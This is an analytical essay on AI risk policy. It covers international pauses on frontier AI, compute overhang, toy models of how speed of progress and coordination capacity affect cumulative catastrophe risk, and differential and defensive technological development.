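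Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would let AI become much more capable before pausing its development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* holds that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Without that agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. They halt frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, according to Gan, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at audited sites.

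Plan A deals with the spread of knowledge by making research public. Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would help people learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. Openness would also make it harder for one country to gain a secret lead through a better method.

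But a breach would be more dangerous under Plan A because it pauses at a high level of capability. *AI breakout time* argues that more capable models speed up the development of their successors, so a party that cheats has less work to do and better tools. In Gan's example, the leader stops near the beginning of the takeoff period. By the end of that period, the same compute produces research ten times as fast. The response window under Plan A could therefore be much shorter than his figures suggest, and the pause is meant to last five years.

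Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the most serious objection to Plan A, which is that companies and countries would spend the 2030s accumulating chips and learning about banned algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, they could race to superintelligence much faster than if nobody had tried Plan A, and more of them could take part.

### Compute overhang

Forethought's warning is a version of a common argument against any pause, that it would create a compute overhang. This is compute that builds up while developers are not allowed to use it for training. The fear is that they would use it all at once when the pause ended, and AI would suddenly become much more capable. If compute doubled every six months, developers would have 64 times as much after a three-year pause and about 1,000 times as much after five years. Under Plan A, anyone who cheated could also start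 using every banned algorithm almost immediately.

The sudden jump might only bring AI to the level it would have reached without a pause. Forethought's concern is that after a long pause, AI systems would become able to improve themselves when compute was plentiful. Without an agreement, they might reach that point while compute was still scarce, which would slow their self-improvement.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without an agreement. If a race would almost certainly kill everyone, as some supporters of restraint believe, a faster race later could hardly be worse. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk is 10 percent without an agreement, 2 percent with one that holds, and 50 percent with one that collapses. Then an agreement reduces total risk only if its chance of collapsing is below one in six.

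Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that broke the agreement would expect both its own chips and its rival's to be destroyed. This might deter a breach, and would remove much of the overhang if deterrence failed. But each government would have to believe that the other would destroy an enormously valuable industry, and trust that nobody would do so by mistake.

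An agreement can prevent an overhang by limiting chip production, as the hardwired pause does. Investors might also buy fewer chips if they expected no new models. Gan's model leaves out this effect because it assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate. Any drop in purchases would be smaller under rules that let companies earn money from existing models. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference. This rule is simple to enforce, but companies with many paying customers would have good reason to keep buying chips that they could later use for training.

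Extra compute also speeds up research less than proportionally. In Gan's model, 64 times as much compute makes research eight times as fast at the same level of capability. The speedup would be smaller still if developers had to wait for the results of one long experiment before planning the next. But a large number of AI systems capable of research might remove other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of skilled engineers.

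If the pause ends on schedule, governments can limit how much compute developers may use for training and raise the limit gradually. They can't do this if the agreement collapses. An overhang is therefore more dangerous if an agreement breaks down than if it ends as planned.

Finally, a faster restart may be acceptable if researchers have used the pause to improve safety. In Gan's simulation, which includes the accumulated compute, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race from the start. It falls to 27 percent after a mutual pause of 12 months and 7 percent after 24 months, because safety knowledge grows during the pause. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff period. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it also completes that period, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

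## Whether faster progress raises or lowers risk once coordination is counted

Technological progress can help both inspectors, through better sensors, and violators, through better algorithms. Whether faster progress makes the world safer therefore depends partly on how it affects the capacity to coordinate, which formal growth models mostly leave out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect progress to bring technical solutions and more spending on safety, but these don't ensure that rivals will hold back together.

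### One model with two opposite results

Let A be the level of technology and C be coordination capacity, and let the hazard rate be A/C. Doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and doubling coordination capacity halves it. Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a higher k means faster progress. Both A and C start at 1, so if one unit of time is a century, the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured coordination capacity or shown that the hazard rate follows this formula.

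Suppose that C = (1 + t)^2, so coordination capacity grows with time alone. Trust between governments might behave like this if it takes years of negotiation to build and faster research doesn't hurry it. Cumulative risk is then

H = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k),

provided that k is below 1. It is 2 when k is 0.5 and 5 when k is 0.8. From k = 1 upward it has no limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. Faster progress makes the world more dangerous.

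Trammell and Aschenbrenner give this counterexample to their own main result, which holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. In their version, the factor that grows with time is a general index of safety policies and tools, so treating it as coordination capacity is a narrower reading.

Now suppose that C = A^3, so technology itself raises coordination capacity, and raises it quickly. This second case is purely an illustration and doesn't come from their paper. Cumulative risk becomes

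H = ∫ (1 + t)^(−2k) dt = 1/(2k − 1),

provided that k is above 0.5. It is 5 when k is 0.6, 1 when k is 1, and a third when k is 2. Faster progress now makes the world safer.

| Speed of progress, k | Cumulative risk if C grows with time | Chance of survival | Cumulative risk if C grows with technology | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% | No limit | 0% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 8% | 5 | 0.7% |
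| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.67 | 19% |
| 1 | No limit | 0% | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | No limit | 0% | 0.33 | 72% |

Coordination capacity probably depends on both time and technology, so we can combine the two cases by letting C = (1 + t)^2 × A^n, where n measures how strongly technology raises coordination capacity. Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 + k(n − 1)), as long as the denominator is positive. If n is 1, cumulative risk is 1 at any speed of progress. If n is 0.5, progress improves coordination, but doubling k from 0.5 to 1 still raises cumulative risk from 1.33 to 2. In this model, faster progress lowers risk only if each 1 percent of progress raises coordination capacity by more than 1 percent.

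The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation is only slightly above this threshold. Once the planner is rich, each 1 percent increase in technology raises the hazard rate by 1 percent, and the planner's safety policy lowers it by about 1.2 percent. If real governments responded a sixth less strongly, the hazard rate would stop falling as technology advanced, and the benefit of faster progress would disappear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that slowing technology could lower cumulative risk only if policy failed severely and lastingly, but with their parameters, a permanent shortfall of a sixth would already be serious.

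Coordination capacity could fall as technology advances. 2PM tells executives that "defense technology never pauses" and presents this as a good way to respond to threats. That may be good advice for a company, but a state that speeds up its weapons research in response to a threat gives its rival a reason to do the same. If both become less willing to negotiate, n is negative, and progress raises the danger in two ways.

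### When institutions follow late

Institutions may respond to technology only after a delay, because regulators need time to learn what an invention does and governments need time to agree on rules. In that case, a burst of progress makes the world more dangerous until institutions catch up. If the world survives that period, it may be safer afterward than it was before the burst.

When coordination lags technology by a fixed delay, total risk is lowest at some intermediate speed of progress. If coordination capacity always equals the cube of the technology level ten years earlier, and technology grows at a constant yearly rate, the safest rate is about 3.3 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, cumulative risk is about 1.7 times as high, because the world spends longer at each level of technology. At 10 percent a year it is about 2.5 times as high, because technology advances much further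 during the ten-year delay. Reducing the delay to five years would double the safest rate. These figures are again illustrations, but they suggest that technology could safely advance faster if institutions adapted more quickly.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes how companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos, DDT and ozone-destroying chemicals as miraculous inventions, with little oversight. Economic growth slowed from about 1970, around when governments began to regulate new technologies much more strictly. Nielsen thinks the slowdown may partly reflect a decision to give up some growth for safety. If so, institutions responded to technology, but decades after some of the harm began.

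But economists disagree about the slowdown. Robert Gordon thinks much of it happened because people can invent things like refrigeration and the combustion engine only once. Nielsen's history is also better evidence about regulation than about coordination between rivals, because a country can ban asbestos without asking its enemies to do the same.

### What the informal debate assumes

People argued on blogs and forums about economic growth and AI risk before Trammell and Aschenbrenner built their model. Much of that disagreement comes from different assumptions about what makes protection grow.

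In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) describes an argument he often hears from academics, philanthropists and engineers that technological, economic and social progress has brought large gains, so contributing to more of it should be very valuable. Applied to catastrophic risk, this argument assumes that people's ability to handle danger keeps growing with technology, as in the second case of the model. History only weakly supports that assumption, because for most of that time nobody had a weapon that could destroy civilisation.

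*How useful is "Progress"?* (Christiano 2013) had already raised the more basic objection that speeding up progress changes how soon the world reaches an outcome but not what the outcome is. This holds if everything speeds up together, including negotiations between governments, and if all the danger is transition risk. If some of the danger is state risk, faster progress would reduce it. And if negotiations stay at their old speed, the outcome may change, because governments will have settled less by the time each invention arrives.

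Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, made a version of that last point about research. "FAI" means friendly AI, a superintelligence that is good for people. Yudkowsky grew up regarding economic growth as a huge part of human welfare, and still thought this roughly true for a future of steady technological progress. But he argued that extra researchers speed up work on friendly AI less than work on unfriendly AI, because friendly AI depends more on insights that build on each other. Developers of unfriendly AI can combine many separate pieces of work, and they gain more from raw computing power. He concluded that "higher economic growth speeds up time and this is not a good thing", in a passage quoted in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*.

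For example, suppose that building superintelligence takes 1,000 researcher-years of work, which any number of people can share, and that making it safe takes eight insights, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. With 100 researchers, superintelligence arrives after ten years, two years after the last insight. If growth doubles the number of researchers, superintelligence arrives after five years, when three of the insights are still missing.

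The part of this argument about computing power has held up well. Gan cites a finding that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The part about safety research is less certain. Yudkowsky was thinking of mathematical work, but many safety researchers now test existing models, and several teams can do that at once if they have enough chips. AI systems that help with research might also shorten the steps that people must take one after another. Growth could also help in ways the argument leaves out, for instance if richer and better-educated societies took the danger more seriously.

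A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* relays a similar argument from another online writer, Wei Dai, that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would give the people working on it more time. But if slower growth halves the speed of both safety research and AI development, safety research that would have been 60 percent complete when superintelligence arrived will still be 60 percent complete. The extra time helps only if safety research slows down less than AI development does, which would follow from Yudkowsky's claim about insights that build on each other.

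One objection to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* is that competition drives risk more than consumption does. If so, C doesn't rise just because people get richer, and growth would have to help in some other way, such as by improving inspections.

The debate returned in 2025 in different terms. Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, recommends the distinction between dynamism and stasis, from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, as a clearer way to criticise controversial AI safety proposals. Postrel favours dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, over stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control.

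A week later, Manheim replied in his newsletter, *Exploring Cooperation*, with an essay called *The Fragility of Naive Dynamism*. He argues that dynamism depends on stable rules. Rivals can learn to cooperate if they face the same situation repeatedly and know roughly what each choice will bring. If technology keeps changing the payoffs, they may no longer know whether they are playing the same game. In the past, new weapons took decades or centuries to change relations between states, so states had time to settle into new arrangements. Manheim's argument therefore fits the case in which institutions adapt late, and if technology moves fast enough, they may never catch up.

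He wants people to build more housing, transport and power plants, whose effects they can largely predict, but to make a collective decision before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. He calls a moderate pace for everything a mediocre solution.

It is hard to know in advance which technologies belong in which group. Manheim's favourite example of a surprise is the car, which he credits with indirectly causing the sexual revolution by letting young people meet away from their families and neighbours. In 1910, better transport would have looked like predictable progress. Nuclear weapons are harder to reconcile with his argument, because they changed the situation suddenly and the superpowers still avoided using them against each other. Manheim replies partly that this may have been luck, and that survivors are badly placed to judge whether it was.

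### Changing the order of inventions

Most of this debate is about the speed of technology as a whole. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the term differential technological development, instead proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent people from ever developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they could influence when it arrived. For example, they could speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

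Suppose a dangerous pathogen becomes easy to make ten years before a vaccine exists, and the chance of catastrophe in between is 1 percent a year. The total chance is about 9.5 percent. If all research runs twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the chance falls to about 4.9 percent. Developing the vaccine ten years sooner, without speeding up the pathogen, would close the gap, and so would delaying the pathogen by ten years. But a government can fund a vaccine by itself, while delaying the pathogen requires everyone else who could make it to hold back too.

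Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having. Opposition to nuclear power has probably kept engineers from exploring some kinds of reactor, by making them expensive rather than by outlawing them. A monopoly can also slow the spread of a technology. American officials pressed ASML to limit sales of its chipmaking machines to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that the machines were surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying them could take well over a decade. Delays of this length could give people time to develop defences, even if the ban or monopoly eventually failed.

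The order in which technologies arrive matters most when one would help people survive another. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, which he feared could produce self-replicating machines that spread through the natural environment. His reasoning was much like McAleese's: superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

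Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk whenever it arrives. Nanotechnology carries a 15 percent risk if it comes first, but only 3 percent if a safe superintelligence already exists. The chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.97, or about 78 percent, if superintelligence comes first, and 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, if nanotechnology does. But if researchers could use the extra time before superintelligence to cut its risk to 8 percent, developing nanotechnology first would also give about 78 percent. They would get that time only if rivals held back, so the best order also depends on how well rivals can coordinate.

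Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, but he finds it increasingly plausible that people will need it to build adequate defences. He wonders whether opinions about what counts as protective follow whichever danger people are discussing most, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

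### Defensive acceleration and its difficulties

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called a related idea defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He wants people to move quickly, especially on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as protection against infectious disease and more secure software. This appeals to people who like technology and distrust central control. It also requires less agreement between rivals, because a country can clean the air in its own schools without trusting anyone abroad. In the model, such defences lower the hazard rate even if C doesn't change. They protect less against superintelligence itself, because nobody has a defence against it comparable to air filters against disease.

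It is often hard to tell whether a technology is defensive. A vaccine can become part of an attack if the attacker vaccinates only its own population. One of Nielsen's examples is the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Many analysts warned that the shield would make the United States more willing to strike first, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. The Soviet Union might then have felt forced to do something drastic. So a defence that a country can build without anyone's consent can still make agreement harder.

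People also disagree about surveillance. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists it among the technologies worth promoting, since it can help governments enforce necessary rules. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He finds that some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive while others call the same technology obviously offensive, and he worries that funders who rely on the label will do harm by mistake. He recommends that several independent groups evaluate each line of work and re-evaluate it as circumstances change.

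Even if experts agreed on the labels, companies might not build the right things. Nielsen argues that markets reward safety when customers can see the danger and suffer from it directly. Three de Havilland Comets, the world's first commercial jets, crashed in their first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on people who never bought the product. Refrigerator manufacturers, for example, replaced ammonia, which was dangerous to have in a kitchen, with chemicals that were safer for the customer but damaged the ozone layer.

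The danger from frontier AI is mostly of the second kind. Customers may stop paying for a model that gives them bad answers, but they have much less reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to cause a catastrophe for everyone. Nielsen suggests taxing risky technology and possibly putting the money into a fund that invests in protective technology. But a tax in one country may only move the work to another, so steering the market can also require coordination.

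Philanthropists have a narrower choice, because they can support protective work without trying to slow progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* distinguishes slowing science from working on goals other than speeding it up. It treats as serious the claim that, other things being equal, safety deserves more attention than faster growth.

### When technologies are coupled

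Two technologies are coupled if speeding up one also speeds up the other. For example, Bostrom wrote in a 2002 paper that nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload a human mind, which means copying it into a computer. Someone who considers uploads a safer route to superintelligence than AI would therefore have a reason to want faster nanotechnology, despite its dangers.

Such a plan can also fail because of coupling, where work on one technology leads to another. In his 2014 book, Bostrom warned that engineers trying to copy brains might first learn enough to build AI that borrows some of the brain's methods. Pursuing the safer technology would then bring about a more dangerous one sooner.

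How much harm this does depends on how closely progress on the two technologies is linked. Suppose a programme brings a protective technology forward by ten years. If it doesn't affect the dangerous technology, defenders gain ten years. If it also brings the dangerous technology forward by eight years, they gain only two. If it brings it forward by twelve, they lose two. The protective technology arrives ten years early in all three cases, so a funder who looks only at that technology can't tell them apart.

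Progress in AI and progress in other fields can speed each other up. Faster and cheaper chips for scientific simulations can also reduce the cost of training AI, and new mathematics may improve its algorithms, so work in other fields can make AI easier to build even if nobody intends it. AI also speeds up biology and engineering. An agreement to restrain it would slow some other technologies, including protective ones, unless existing models and specialised systems could do the same work.

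### If AI is held back and everything else speeds up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result covers only sector-neutral acceleration, so it doesn't show what would happen if rivals restrained AI while the rest of technology accelerated. The effect would depend on how the acceleration changed the background risk, the strength of the agreement, and the time researchers need to make superintelligence safe.

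An example with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose the agreement must last 20 years, until safety research is finished. Each year it has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. Half of all collapses cause a catastrophe, and after the others the parties restore the agreement. Background risk adds 0.1 percent a year. The yearly hazard is therefore 0.6 percent. Over 20 years, this makes H 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe about 11 percent.

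Now suppose that everything except frontier AI advances twice as fast, and that this doubles background risk to 0.2 percent a year. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under different assumptions about the agreement and safety research.

| Effect of faster progress on the agreement | Safety research still takes 20 years | Safety research takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating becomes easier, and the yearly chance of collapse rises to 2% | 21% | 11% |
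| Verification improves more, and the yearly chance of collapse falls to 0.5% | 9% | 4% |

Faster progress could therefore almost double the risk or cut it by more than half. In the upper-right case, the agreement is weaker but needs to last only half as long, so the risk is the same as without the acceleration. If safety research still takes 20 years, faster progress must cut the agreement's yearly chance of collapse below 0.8 percent to lower the risk. An agreement only as strong as before would not be enough, because background risk has risen.

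Regular tests of inspectors would do the most to show which row is closer to the truth. Testers could estimate the smallest project capable of breaking the agreement, then measure how small a project inspectors can reliably find. Suppose a violation needs 10,000 chips today and inspectors can find any site with at least 1,000, which gives them a tenfold margin. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, while inspectors only halve the size of the smallest site they can find, the margin disappears in just under six years. If all research ran twice as fast, it would disappear in less than three. But if inspectors were improving faster than algorithms, the same acceleration would make the margin grow faster.

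To choose between the columns, we would need to know whether safety research speeds up too. Researchers could give similar teams different amounts of staff, compute and help from existing AI, and measure how long each takes to reach the same safety target. If doubling these resources nearly halved the time, Yudkowsky's worry would be much weaker. If it made little difference, faster progress elsewhere would use up the time that an agreement was supposed to provide. Even a good experiment would leave some doubt, because meeting a safety target doesn't show how far the hazard has fallen.

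Historical research could show whether institutions take a fixed number of years to respond to a dangerous technology or respond more quickly when technology moves faster. The first nuclear test was in 1945, and the first treaty limiting tests came 18 years later. One case is weak evidence, but a larger study could compare when each technology became dangerous with when effective controls began. The sample would have to include technologies that never came under control, or institutions would look faster than they are. If the delay is the same for fast and slow technologies, faster progress would leave more dangerous inventions uncontrolled at any one time.

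Finally, whether the acceleration raises or lowers total risk depends on whether faster biology would bring defences or new pathogens first. The example assumes that it would double background risk, but better vaccines and disease monitoring could lower that risk instead. If background risk fell to 0.05 percent a year and safety research still took 20 years, the acceleration would lower total risk even if it weakened the agreement slightly, as long as the agreement's yearly chance of collapse stayed below 1.1 percent. If faster biology instead raised background risk above 0.6 percent a year, the acceleration would raise total risk over those 20 years even if nobody ever broke the agreement.
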